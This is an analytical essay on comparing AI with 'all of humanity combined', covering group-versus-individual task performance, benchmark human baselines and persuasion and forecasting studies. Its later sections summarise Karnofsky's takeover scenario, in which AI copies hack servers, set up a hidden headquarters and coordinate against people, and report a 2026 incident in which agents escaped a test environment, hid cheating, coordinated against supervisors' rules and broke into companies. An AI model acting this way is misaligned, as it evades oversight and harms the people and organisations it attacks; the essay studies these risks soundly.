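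Real tasks don't divide into types as neatly as these four. *The Task Space*, the study that compared groups with individuals on 20 tasks, used results from 15 of them to predict results on the other five. Predictions based on a well-known set of task types from the 1980s were no better than guessing the average for every task. Predictions based on ratings of each task on 24 features were much better.

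The four types are only a rough guide. Writing advertisements and making words from a set of letters both count as generating ideas, but groups beat the best individual only at making words. Knowledge at Wharton, an online magazine from the business school where much of the research took place, explains that everyone can quickly see when somebody has found a word, while groups writing a slogan disagree about which is best. The formula used for the proof would therefore be a poor fit for finding the best slogan.

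### Ten people or one person ten times as fast

In *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace, who ran the reading group on Bostrom's book, compares working faster with adding people. If the task is to find a fact on the internet quickly, she writes, someone working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner. Ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit faster than one, depending on how much their performance varies and whether they find a clever way to complement each other.

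Those two conditions can make a large difference. Suppose the fact is on one of 100 pages and each page takes a minute to read. One person reading the pages in random order needs 50.5 minutes on average, and someone ten times as fast needs about 5. Ten people working separately, each in their own random order, need 9.6 minutes because they often read pages that someone else has already ruled out. That is about five times as fast as one person. With ideal coordination, they split the pages equally and need 5.5 minutes, which is about nine times as fast as one person.

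Ten people gain much less when part of the job takes everyone the same time. Truchet, Richoux and Codognet (2012), in *Prediction of Parallel Speed-ups for Las Vegas Algorithms*, worked out how much time is saved by running many copies of a program that searches at random and stopping when the first one succeeds. The same mathematics applies to people who search independently. Suppose every search takes at least x₀ minutes, plus a random time that averages r minutes. Then n searchers are faster than one by a factor of

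(x₀ + r) / (x₀ + r/n).

The formula assumes an exponential distribution for the random part, meaning that someone who has searched for an hour is no closer to success than someone who has just begun.

Suppose one person takes a minute to read a question and then an average of ten minutes to find the answer, for a total of 11 minutes. Ten people working at the same time need an average of 2 minutes, so they are 5.5 times as fast. One person working at ten times normal speed needs only 1.1 minutes, because she also reads the question faster. It would take 100 ordinary people to match her, and no number of them could finish in under a minute.

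Suppose each person needs ten minutes to read the question, and the search would take one person one minute. Ten people who split the search need 10.1 minutes, against 11 for one person, so Grace is right that they are only a bit faster in this case. But if no part of the job takes a fixed time, x₀ is zero and ten people are exactly ten times as fast as one.

Truchet and colleagues checked predictions made in this way against a real search program on three standard problems. The predictions were very close for up to 100 processors and off by about 20% at 256. Human searchers would probably fit the formula less well, because they tend to look in the same places.

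Grace suggests more generally that a fast system can do anything a comparable group can do, at least as well. She considers one counterexample, that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches. She answers that a single fast system could try different approaches at different times. For the chip, an optics specialist working at ten times normal speed would first have to learn chemistry and circuit design, but could fit a century of study into a decade. An AI may start with an advantage over the specialist if it has already learned all three subjects.

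### What 200,000 years of work can buy

A bar can also be measured by the amount of human work it represents. Genewein and colleagues' minimum standard for superintelligence involves tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. If "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000, that is at least 200,000 person-years, or 5,000 forty-year careers. A system ten times as fast would have to outdo all that work in one year.

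Ngo describes AI systems by the people they can beat. A "t-AGI" beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t, which might be a second, an hour or a month. A "(t, n)-AGI" beats any group of n people who work together for time t. By superintelligence he typically means a (1 year, 8 billion)-AGI, which would have to beat eight billion people working together for a year. They would put in eight billion person-years, 40,000 times as many as the 20,000 experts would put in.

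But more person-years don't always set a higher bar. The chip takes six years even with ideal coordination, so eight billion people can't make it in one. The 20,000 experts can make it within their ten years if they include the right specialists and we ignore their older tools. An AI that needed eight years would beat eight billion people working for one year but lose to the 20,000 experts.

Ngo argues that a year is enough for basically everything. Some projects take people longer, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, but he says they can almost always be broken into smaller tasks that don't require a view of the whole. However, some of these tasks may have to wait for others. A reader of his post also objected that some things take one person more than a year, such as learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon. Dividing a surgeon's training among many students would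 not produce a surgeon.

Person-years also count everyone's time equally. In the example of the proof, the best mathematician does in one year what would take anyone else 100. In chess, a million weaker players who spend ten seconds on the same position as the best player add person-years but don't improve the best player's choice.

The count also leaves out what people learned before they started. Another reader of Ngo's post gave the example of Edward Witten, a leading string theorist, who could answer many questions in his field instantly because he had spent years building up intuitions about it. An instant answer takes almost no person-years. Ngo replied that testing an AI on the specific questions an expert has been studying isn't a fair comparison. But the same problem affects the 5,000 careers, because experts who begin with twenty years of experience will achieve far more in ten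 years than equally talented beginners, even though both groups put in 200,000 person-years.

The same reader observed that two tasks can take a person equally long and still require very different abilities. He compared summarizing a 10,000-page book with doing a month of original work on lidar, which measures distances with laser light. He had once helped design an unusual type of lidar, and over a month or two he had developed a set of concepts suited to it that nobody had written down. Ngo thought the two tasks were less different than this suggests, because summarizing a book well also requires exploring a web of new concepts.

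Each extra person-year usually adds less than the one before. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three AI companies with the same total computing power. The ordinary company has 4,000 employees and works for a year. The slow company has 800 employees, none better than the ordinary company's median researcher, and works for a week. The third has 200,000 employees, all world-class, and works for fifty years.

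The ordinary company puts in about 250 times as many person-years as the slow one, and Greenblatt and Lifland guess that it would make at least ten times as much progress. The third company puts in 2,500 times as many person-years as the ordinary one, and its people are better, but Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess is that it would make only about 20 times as much progress.

Part of the reason is that people get in each other's way. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that going from 800 employees to 4,000 only about triples the amount of useful labour, and that going from 4,000 to 200,000 only about triples it again. AI research also depends on experiments, which need computing power that extra employees don't bring. All of these figures are guesses, and they might be much too low for a subject like pure mathematics, but they would have to be more than 100 times too low for progress to keep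 up with person-years.

Person-years also don't measure differences in the quality of work. Grace points out that a baker can improve by baking cakes faster, baking more or baking better ones. It's clear what ten times as fast or ten times as many means, but much less clear what it would mean for a cake, or a mind, to be ten times as good. Bostrom uses "quality superintelligence" for a system that can do intellectual tasks that people in practice can't, even if it's no faster than people at the tasks they can do. On the tasks people can't do, 5,000 careers might produce no more than one.

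### Every task or most tasks

The AI in the table beats actual organization at all four tasks, separate efforts at three and ideal coordination at one or two. If a superintelligence has to win every task, the AI qualifies only against actual organization. If winning most tasks is enough, the AI also qualifies against separate efforts, but still not against ideal coordination.

Forecasts and definitions differ on how many tasks an AI must win. The survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* asked experts about a machine that surpasses "every human in most professions". Such a machine must beat everyone in those professions, but it could still be worse than people in nearly half of all professions. Genewein and colleagues' "virtually all" is stricter, but leaves the number of allowed exceptions undefined.

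The word "most" also makes the verdict depend on which tasks are on the list. Suppose the list gains two more additive tasks, such as labelling photographs and proofreading, and the AI again produces less than a million people working separately. It now wins three of six tasks against separate efforts, which isn't most of them. Counting each language as a separate translation task could add dozens of defeats, while including dozens of board games would add wins.

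"Every" avoids that problem but gets harder to satisfy as the list of tasks grows. If results were independent, a system with a 99% chance of winning each of 1,000 tasks would almost certainly win more than 970 of them, but it would have only about a one in 23,000 chance of winning them all. Uneven abilities make "every" even harder to satisfy. Genewein and colleagues warn that AI may be "jagged" compared with people, far ahead at some tasks and behind at others. A jagged system could lead at most tasks for years before it led at all of them.

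Beating groups at every task can require a much better machine than beating them at most tasks. In *The Task Space*, groups beat the best individual in only 26% of conditions, so a machine slightly better than that individual would have beaten the groups in about three-quarters of them. To beat the groups in every condition, it would have had to be more than 60% better than the best individual, because the groups' largest advantage was 60%.

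Another option is to average over all tasks, which lets a large lead at one task make up for losses at others. But averaging multiples fails with the tasks in the table. Separate workers never make the chip, so the AI is infinitely better than they are at making it, and its average lead would be infinite even if it lost at everything else.

### How large a lead counts as winning

Definitions also differ on how clearly the AI has to win. The survey asked about a machine that "greatly surpasses" people, without giving a figure. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* does give one. For each family of tasks, it compares the AI's average score, q_A, with the average score of a group of human experts, q_H. The AI's margin is

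m = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √k),

where k is the number of tasks in the family and s measures how much the difference between the two scores varies from task to task. The AI wins the family if m reaches a threshold, for which the paper suggests 2. The share of families that it wins is its coverage, which has to be 100%.

This margin measures how confident one can be that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose the AI averages 71 points and the experts average 70, with s equal to 10. On 100 tasks, m is 1 and the AI fails. On 400 tasks with the same averages, m is 2 and it passes. A longer test therefore lets an AI pass with a smaller lead. The margin is a sensible way to decide whether an AI is better than a group of experts at all, but it can't show that the AI greatly surpasses them.

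An alternative is to require a fixed multiple of humanity's performance, such as twice as much, but this works only for tasks where the result can be doubled. In translation, the AI would need to translate two million letters a day, twice what people achieve with ideal coordination. A multiple would also work for the chip, if doubling means finishing in three years instead of six. But people already find the strongest move in 82 of 100 chess positions and have a 64% chance of proving a theorem, so no AI could double either result. For tasks like these, the required lead could be based on how often each side fails. An AI would then count as twice as good at chess if it missed the strongest move in 9 of the 100 positions and people missed it in 18.

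## Which groups of people have AI systems been tested against?

AI systems have usually been tested against a few dozen people, and the way the organizers combine those people's results can decide whether the AI wins. For example, the research organization Epoch AI ran a competition at MIT in 2025 to find out how well people do on FrontierMath, a set of 300 math problems that range from undergraduate level to ones that challenge the world's best mathematicians. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, about forty specialists and exceptionally strong undergraduates formed eight teams of four or five. They had four and a half hours for 23 problems and could use the internet, but not AI.

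The average team solved 19% of the problems, and most teams solved between 13% and 26%. Together, the eight teams solved eight problems, or 35%, counting any problem that at least one team solved. OpenAI's model o4-mini solved five, or 22%, which was more than the average team, about one fewer than the strongest team, and three fewer than the teams combined.

Each team's score reflects actual organization on a small scale, because its members divided up the work and talked to each other. The 35% figure treats the eight teams as separate efforts and counts a problem as solved if any team solved it. This rule somewhat favors the humans, because Epoch AI already knew the answers and the teams didn't have to agree on which of theirs was right.

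Another reason Epoch AI considers 35% too generous is that the humans had eight attempts at each problem, while the AI had one. It suggests a fair figure is between 20% and 30%. But 35% could be too low as a measure of what the forty people could have done together, because the harder problems came from four fields and no team had specialists in all four. For example, a coordinator could have put all the topologists on the topology problems.

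Researchers can pool AI systems' attempts too. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that 127 runs of various models had together solved 165 of 290 problems, or 57%. Epoch AI estimates that the pooled human teams would solve 52% of the full benchmark. The two figures are hard to compare because there were 127 AI runs but only eight human teams, and because the human estimate is uncertain. Epoch AI got it by adjusting the competition results for difficulty, and the same adjustment would give o4-mini 37% on the full benchmark, where it actually scored 19%. Much stronger models have also been released since.

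At the 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where teams of three students share one computer, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11. Combining the solutions of all the human teams would at most have produced a tie. The contest is only for students, so the result doesn't show how the system would do against a team of the world's best programmers.

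In an earlier test, in May 2017, five leading Chinese Go professionals played as one team against AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, and lost. They could discuss each move, but the task of choosing a move can't be divided among players, so discussion probably helped them little. That week AlphaGo also beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, so the results don't show whether five players were any better than one.

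### When "humans" score 100%

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of candidate puzzles on 407 members of the public, who worked individually at computers in a conference room. They earned $5 for each puzzle they solved, plus a fee.

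Between two and ten people tried each puzzle in the final set, and at least two people solved every one. Yet people succeeded in only 66% of their attempts at individual test grids, or 75% when Chollet and colleagues grouped the results by puzzle. It is therefore possible to say that humans score 100% or that humans score 66%, and to mean the same people on the same day. The 100% is a separate-efforts figure, slightly stricter than usual because two people have to succeed instead of one. The 66% describes a typical person. An AI that solved 85% of the puzzles would be ahead of the typical person and behind the pool. (The best models scored 3% in May 2025, but scores have risen a great deal since.)

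Going from one figure to the other takes very few people. If everyone had an independent 66% chance at every puzzle, at least one person in a group of five would succeed 99.5% of the time. Real groups need to be larger, because some puzzles are hard for nearly everybody. *H-ARC* (2024) reports results for the earlier ARC puzzles. About ten people recruited online tried each puzzle, with three attempts per person, and at least one person succeeded on 98.8% of the puzzles.

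The human pool's 100% on ARC-AGI-2 was guaranteed, however, because Chollet and colleagues left out any puzzle that fewer than two people had solved. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning by analogy, kept such tasks. People averaged 69% on it, and 96% of its 200 tasks were solved by at least two people. One of the eight exceptions depended on Kepler's second law of planetary motion, which only one of that task's six participants knew. A larger pool would presumably have included more people who knew the law.

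ARC Prize, the foundation behind these puzzles, also says that humans solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to ARC-AGI-2. If it counts successes as it did for ARC-AGI-2, this means that each task can be solved by someone, even if no single person can solve them all.

The choice of human score has already affected how people describe AI progress. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private tasks of the original ARC-AGI-1 scored 97% and 98%, and that each task was solved by at least one of them. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on a similar set of tasks, at an estimated cost of $20,000 per task. Chollet and colleagues write that this surpassed "the nominal human baseline". It was about ten points below each of the two testers' scores.

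### Problems that nobody has solved

An AI that attempts an open problem in mathematics is compared with everyone who has ever worked on it. Nobody recruited these people or told them what to try. Researchers chose for their own reasons whether to work on the problem, so an AI that solves it has done something that humanity as actually organized has not.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, chose 68 of the 652 that were still open in August 2026, looking for the most interesting and difficult. For each one, an AI had to write a proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. It had one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computing and 72 hours.

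A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts with larger budgets. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved five in all, at a cost of more than $220,000.

Two out of 68 compares with a score of zero for humanity, because Bloom chose only problems that nobody had solved. By contrast, the selection for ARC-AGI-2 guaranteed humans full marks. Somebody has solved 565 of the 1,217 problems on Bloom's site, and none of those solutions count for humanity here. Including them would make the comparison more even, but an AI could have learned many of the published proofs during training.

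Solving a problem that is "unsolved by humanity" is more impressive the harder people have tried to solve it. Suppose a mathematician who spends a year on a certain problem has a 1% chance of solving it. If ten people have each spent a year on it, the chance that they all failed is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so it isn't surprising that the problem is still open. If 500 people have, the chance that they all failed is less than 1%, so a problem that is still open after that much work is probably much harder than we supposed.

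This makes many AI successes hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, which introduced another collection of open problems, lists "How hard had humans previously tried to solve them?" among the questions that earlier successes had left unanswered. For similar reasons, Bloom has criticized using his own website to measure AI progress. He writes that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the website made them popular, and that the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The AI may therefore have outperformed very few people on those problems.

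He makes exceptions for three famous problems that many papers had addressed. One is the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. He selected the 68 with this in mind, and says that most of them have received a lot of attention in the past few decades.

Problem 1 on Erdős's list is the best example. It asks how small the largest number in a set of whole numbers can be, for a set of a given size, if all its subsets must have different sums. The powers of two work, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 never give the same total twice. But 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work, and their largest number is 7 instead of 8. Erdős conjectured that the largest number is always at least some fixed fraction of the largest in a same-sized set of powers of two. The problem dates from 1931, when he was 18, and he later called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra disproved the conjecture by showing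 that the fraction can be as small as one likes. It did so during the main test, but the solution cost $405, so it doesn't count towards the official score of two.

Nobody knows how many hours people had spent even on Problem 1. The number of papers with partial results is a better guide than the problem's age, because people can leave a problem alone for decades. But that number leaves out everyone who tried and published nothing. Erdős offered prizes for some problems, and the amounts reflected how important or difficult he thought they were. Bloom's list includes problems with large prizes and others with none. His judgement that they attracted attention is valuable, but it doesn't show whether Astra's two official successes beat the work of twenty people or two thousand.

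On the other hand, the AI had to write its proofs in Lean, which is more than journals require of mathematicians. The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet translated into Lean. An AI could find a correct argument and still run out of money before it finished the Lean version. The AI also had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, so it could build on the work of the people it was competing with.

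Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026. The count includes solutions found without AI, so it doesn't measure AI's performance alone, but many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. If AI found most of the 17, it made more progress on these problems in three months than mathematicians had in decades, although mathematicians had also spread their effort over thousands of other problems.

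Results that companies announce are weaker evidence than a test with a fixed list of problems. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao, who points out that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose the number of attempts, the cost or how much mathematicians helped. In Epoch AI's extra attempts, Astra solved two of its five problems only once in three tries each. Someone who heard only about the two successful tries would have overestimated its reliability.

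### Teams of forecasters

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, predicts that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people, "particularly teams of humans", at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. It also predicts that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks where human limitations matter as much as they do in chess. In many others, they argue, chance limits how well anyone can do, and people are already close to that limit.

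Forecasting suits teams because people can average their predictions, which is another way to combine separate efforts. Suppose ten forecasters are each typically 10 percentage points away from the best possible forecast, and their errors are independent. Their average will typically be about 3 points away. An AI with a typical error of 5 points would be more accurate than any one of them but less accurate than their average. Real forecasters read the same news, so their errors overlap and averaging helps less.

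Results from Metaculus, a forecasting website, fit this pattern. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that one bot finished 33rd in a field of 1,130 people in the site's spring 2026 contest. It also ranked 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone ahead of it had answered that many. Metaculus separately compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of bots, and as of that report the professionals had won every comparison. The AI side of these tests is large, with 173 bots forecasting on 297 scored questions in a tournament Metaculus ran in early 2026.

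The professionals' lead may not last. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from mid-2026, puts the best human forecasters slightly ahead of the top AI systems but predicts parity within about six months. A few of the top human forecasters said they were no longer confident of beating the AI systems. Dan Schwarz, who runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, says in The Transcript Desk's *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that AI is already at least competitive with "teams of humans working together", though he has a commercial interest in people believing this.

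*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already falsified or soon to be. For forecasting, these results support at most "soon to be". Even if AI matched humans, that wouldn't falsify the prediction, since Narayanan and Kapoor said only that AI wouldn't do meaningfully better.

### Persuaders working alone

The strongest evidence on persuasion comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute. AI systems and people tried to change strangers' opinions on British political issues in typed conversations. The strangers rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. The table gives the average change, compared with people who chatted with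 an AI about something neutral.

| Persuaders | Number of people | Change in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 |
| AI | – | About 13 |

These are averages for individuals. Counting only the best person would not have changed the result, because the most persuasive individual, a coached debater, managed an estimated 9.9 points. In another experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by about 21p per person, while professional canvassers increased them by about 7p.

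Hackenburg and colleagues tested AI against individual debaters rather than teams. The debaters voted together on which issues to argue about, but each held their conversations alone. The study shows that AI can beat the best of the experts tested, but not how it would do against a group.

A group might do much better, because the AI won largely by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of human length at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. The conversations with the most factual claims also changed people's minds most, whether or not the claims were accurate.

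Six debaters writing different paragraphs at the same time could together match the length of the AI's messages, though not its speed. They would lose some of the benefit if they repeated or contradicted one another. The study's debaters also had less support than ordinary campaign staff, who would have prepared answers to paste in. The software blocked pasting and prevented people from typing while they waited for a reply.

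The results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that people are already close to the limit at persuasion, at least for a person typing alone. But the study doesn't directly test their prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. They had already dismissed tests with small donations because people often give to charity voluntarily. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen to about 2 points and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither had a detectable effect on donations.

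None of these tests compares an AI with ideally coordinated people. To make that comparison, the organizers would have to try many ways of arranging the same group, such as pooling the mathematicians by specialism or having debaters write together, and they could never be sure they had found the best. Existing tests can still show that an AI falls short of ideally coordinated people. If bots lose to a team of professional forecasters as it works now, they would also lose to the same team under its best arrangement, which is by definition at least as good. A win for the AI is weaker evidence, because the same people might have won with better coordination. AlphaGo would probably have beaten the five Go players however they organized themselves, because they had little to organize, but the same can't be assumed of 56 debaters who never had the chance to work together.

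## Which reading suits a definition, a forecast or a judgement of danger?

A definition of superintelligence can refer to ideally coordinated people even though nobody has tested an AI against them. Engineers compare real engines with a perfect one that nobody can build, and the comparison is useful because physics gives a formula for the perfect engine's efficiency. There is no such formula for the most that eight billion people could achieve, so the definition's usefulness depends on how well people can estimate it.

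Ideal coordination has a clear advantage as a definition because it avoids disputes about whether to compare the AI with an individual or a group. Humanity would use whichever does better, such as one person to choose a chess move or a million to translate letters. The meaning also stays the same when institutions change. Suppose instead that superintelligence meant outperforming humanity as it is actually organized, and an AI was slightly better than the world's drug companies at finding drugs. If the companies then agreed to share their data, the AI might stop being a superintelligence even though it hadn't changed.

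The objection that nobody can observe ideal coordination matters more for some tasks than for others. For an indivisible task, the bar is close to what the best expert does. For an additive task, it is at least the average person's output times the number of people, which a researcher can estimate from a sample. The bar is difficult to estimate for searches in which people build on each other's partial results, and for joint-specialism tasks such as making a chip. In the earlier example, an AI that needed eight years to make a chip lost to an ideally coordinated industry that needed six. In reality, nobody would know whether the industry needed six years or nine, and therefore whether the AI had lost.

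Much of science and engineering consists of tasks like these, so the definition would often leave it unclear whether a particular system was a superintelligence. That is acceptable in philosophy, but a judge deciding whether a company has built an illegal machine needs a definite answer.

### Volume of work

The separate-efforts reading suits claims about how much work an AI can do. If a company claims that its AI can translate as much as everyone alive, it is fair to check this by adding up what people could translate separately, because translating their own letters takes little organization. This also avoids guessing how well the world's translation agencies might one day cooperate.

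But the same method would let an AI outperform humanity by making a single chip, and it also counts work that nobody needs. If only 40 billion parish register entries are left to transcribe, an AI that can transcribe 800 billion a day is no more useful than one that can transcribe 40 billion.

### A forecast that someone has to settle

For a forecast, using actual organization as the benchmark lets people look up what humanity achieved. Firms report their sales and mathematicians publish their proofs, so whoever judges the forecast can compare these with what an AI produced.

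By 2031, drug companies will presumably rely on AI for much of their research, so progress in AI could raise the benchmark and make the forecast less likely to come true. A forecaster can avoid this by comparing the AI with a past year's record.

If the benchmark is actual organization, neglected problems, such as the forgotten Erdős problems that Bloom complained about, also count as hard. A forecaster who wanted to be proved right could fill a list with such problems. To prevent this, the question could include only tasks that many people are known to have worked on.

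A single question, even a well-written one, is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, because an event correctly given a 70% chance may still not happen. It takes roughly 90 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 70% predictions come true 70% of the time from one whose 70% predictions come true 60% of the time. Splitting "all of humanity combined" into fifty tasks would help, but less than fifty independent questions would, because a single new model might settle most of the tasks at once.

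### What people can organize in time

None of the three readings fits a judgement of danger very well. People would reorganize in response to an attack, so they could do more than they can under their usual arrangements, but they would never reach ideal coordination.

Suppose a hostile AI needs three days to take control of a country's power grid, and 5,000 security engineers working together could stop it. The world has far more than 5,000, but only 500 are working on the attack by the third day, and gathering 5,000 takes two weeks. The AI wins, though it would have lost if people had been ideally coordinated or if it had needed a month. The outcome depends on how much people can organize before the AI takes control.

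Whoever defines a benchmark decides how the people in it coordinate, but in a real conflict an AI could disrupt their coordination by disabling their telephones, spreading false reports or paying some of them to help it.

In the online discussion of "overwhelming superintelligence", the participant who counted only the human intelligence that people can effectively coordinate applied the same limit to machines, treating a million AI copies that can't cooperate as a million small problems.

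The person who proposed the term agreed with critics that people's defences matter too, but saw this as an advantage because it points to two ways of staying safe: building less powerful AI or making civilization harder to overwhelm. One critic answered that people need to know which kind of AI they face. He thought controlling an AI is basically hopeless above some level of capability, while good defences could decide the outcome below it. Using a single word for both kinds, he argued, would hide the difference that matters most for planning.

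A discussion in *Superintelligence 8* gives an example of a defence that doesn't require people to match the AI. One participant worried about an AI that traded shares so well that it made trillions of dollars. Another replied that the world would close the stock markets before it let one trader dominate them. The AI could therefore outperform all human traders combined and still be stopped. However, closing the markets would take coordination, since any country that kept its exchange open could attract everyone else's business.

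### Several hundred million copies

The best-known argument that AI could win such a conflict is Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that AIs about as capable as a person working remotely could win through their numbers and resources, without the vastly superior intelligence that earlier writers had imagined. By "defeat" he means that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained.

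He bases his estimate on a report by Ajeya Cotra, which uses comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing power such an AI would need. Suppose the first one arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ operations to train and needs 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. Then the computing power used in training could run it for

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky calls this several hundred million, and compares it with a working-age population of about five billion. He says the report's central estimates would give an even higher number, but at a later date.

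Five billion people still outnumber 300 million copies, so Karnofsky's argument also depends on the number of copies growing. The copies could earn money as programmers, scientists or traders and use it to rent more computers. They could also find ways to run more copies on the same hardware. He thinks their number could quickly reach billions.

The AIs would need what he calls an "AI headquarters" to avoid being switched off. Human allies might rent property for them, or the AIs might take over a company's servers while appearing to do their normal work. From there they could develop weapons or break into other people's computer systems. Keeping the number of AIs small wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since one AI could hack into enough servers to copy itself and start earning money.

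Karnofsky assumes that the AIs all work together against humanity, including most of those that people rely on for help. In a footnote, he suggests they could open email accounts and write to each other. The humans behave much as they do now. Companies deploy AI because it is profitable, some people help the AIs for money or under threat, and the authorities may not understand what is happening. The "all of us combined" in the title is therefore close to actual organization, but with some people working for the AIs.

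This makes it hard to accept his statement that "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". If half of the 300 million copies act together against 1% of the five billion people, the AIs outnumber the people by 150 million to 50 million. If only a tenth of the copies act together, the AIs are outnumbered by 50 million to 30 million, even though the totals haven't changed.

### Would the AIs work together?

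Readers of Karnofsky's essay questioned this premise more than his arithmetic. One argued that corporations would run most AIs and would use other AIs to watch them. Each owner could inspect its own systems, but systems with different owners would have no obvious way to inspect each other. The reader also suspected that anything that helped AIs trust each other would help people supervise them too. For example, if AIs plotted by email, a person could pretend to be an AI and ask about the plan.

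Karnofsky asks in his essay whether AIs could defeat humanity if they tried, and leaves for later whether they would try. That division is reasonable, but the ability to coordinate is part of the first question, because a population that can't trust its own members may be unable to win however much it wants to.

Another reader compared the scenario to a slave revolt and pointed out that such revolts have usually failed. The reader added that coordinating billions of AIs would probably require an AI government, which people could disrupt. Someone also asked whether clashes between civilizations were already a preview of such a conflict, and one reader gave the Spanish conquistadors as an example. Both comparisons involve humans on both sides, so neither helps much in estimating how well copies of one program would cooperate.

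The number of copies is also uncertain. One reader estimated it differently, using the rule of thumb that the computing power used to train a language model can generate about as much text as the model trained on, give or take a factor of ten. Suppose a model trains on 30 trillion tokens and each copy produces ten tokens a second. Each copy then produces about 315 million tokens a year, so the developer could run about 95,000 copies for a year, far fewer than 300 million. The number would be higher if developers trained on much more data, including AI-generated data. The reader still came to agree with most of Karnofsky's argument.

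A longer critique considered what the world might be like in 2036. At 2021 prices, 10³⁰ operations would cost about $10 trillion, so governments would probably be involved, and the United States and China would be competing to reach that scale first. The winner would have perhaps six months to two years before rivals caught up. Hundreds of millions of new workers would also need jobs and managers, and no organization has ever absorbed so many so quickly. According to the critique, though, Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't depend on such a large number. The critique adds that governments might build the headquarters themselves, as guarded laboratories with their own power supply.

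Readers also disagreed about what the AIs would need after winning, when there would be no people to run power stations and repair machines. One reader thought the AIs could rely on existing chips and scrap metal for decades while they built everything else they needed. Another replied that even this would take at least many thousands of humanlike robots, though a million would probably be enough.

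### What has changed since 2022

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes agents that tried to hide their cheating and coordination and told one another they were breaking their supervisors' rules. METR, a research organization that investigated the attack, found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined it.

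The incident makes Karnofsky's premise more believable than it was in 2022, since hundreds of AIs worked together without anyone telling them to. But the agents all belonged to one company and were working on the same kind of assignment, whereas his scenario requires AIs with different owners to cooperate around the world. The incident also supports the reader who thought that communication among AIs would help their supervisors, because investigators used the agents' messages to reconstruct what had happened, though only after the attack.

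Karnofsky also assumed that AIs could find security holes. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI's system reached four other services besides Hugging Face, Anthropic's models gained unauthorized access to three organizations, and a Meta model hacked another company. Karnofsky had predicted that scattered incidents like these would happen and that they wouldn't persuade the world to stop using AI.

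### What the bills would ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. The bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

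Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. An AI qualifies if its capabilities "match or exceed" human ones "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints a press release that instead gives the first definition as an AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains".

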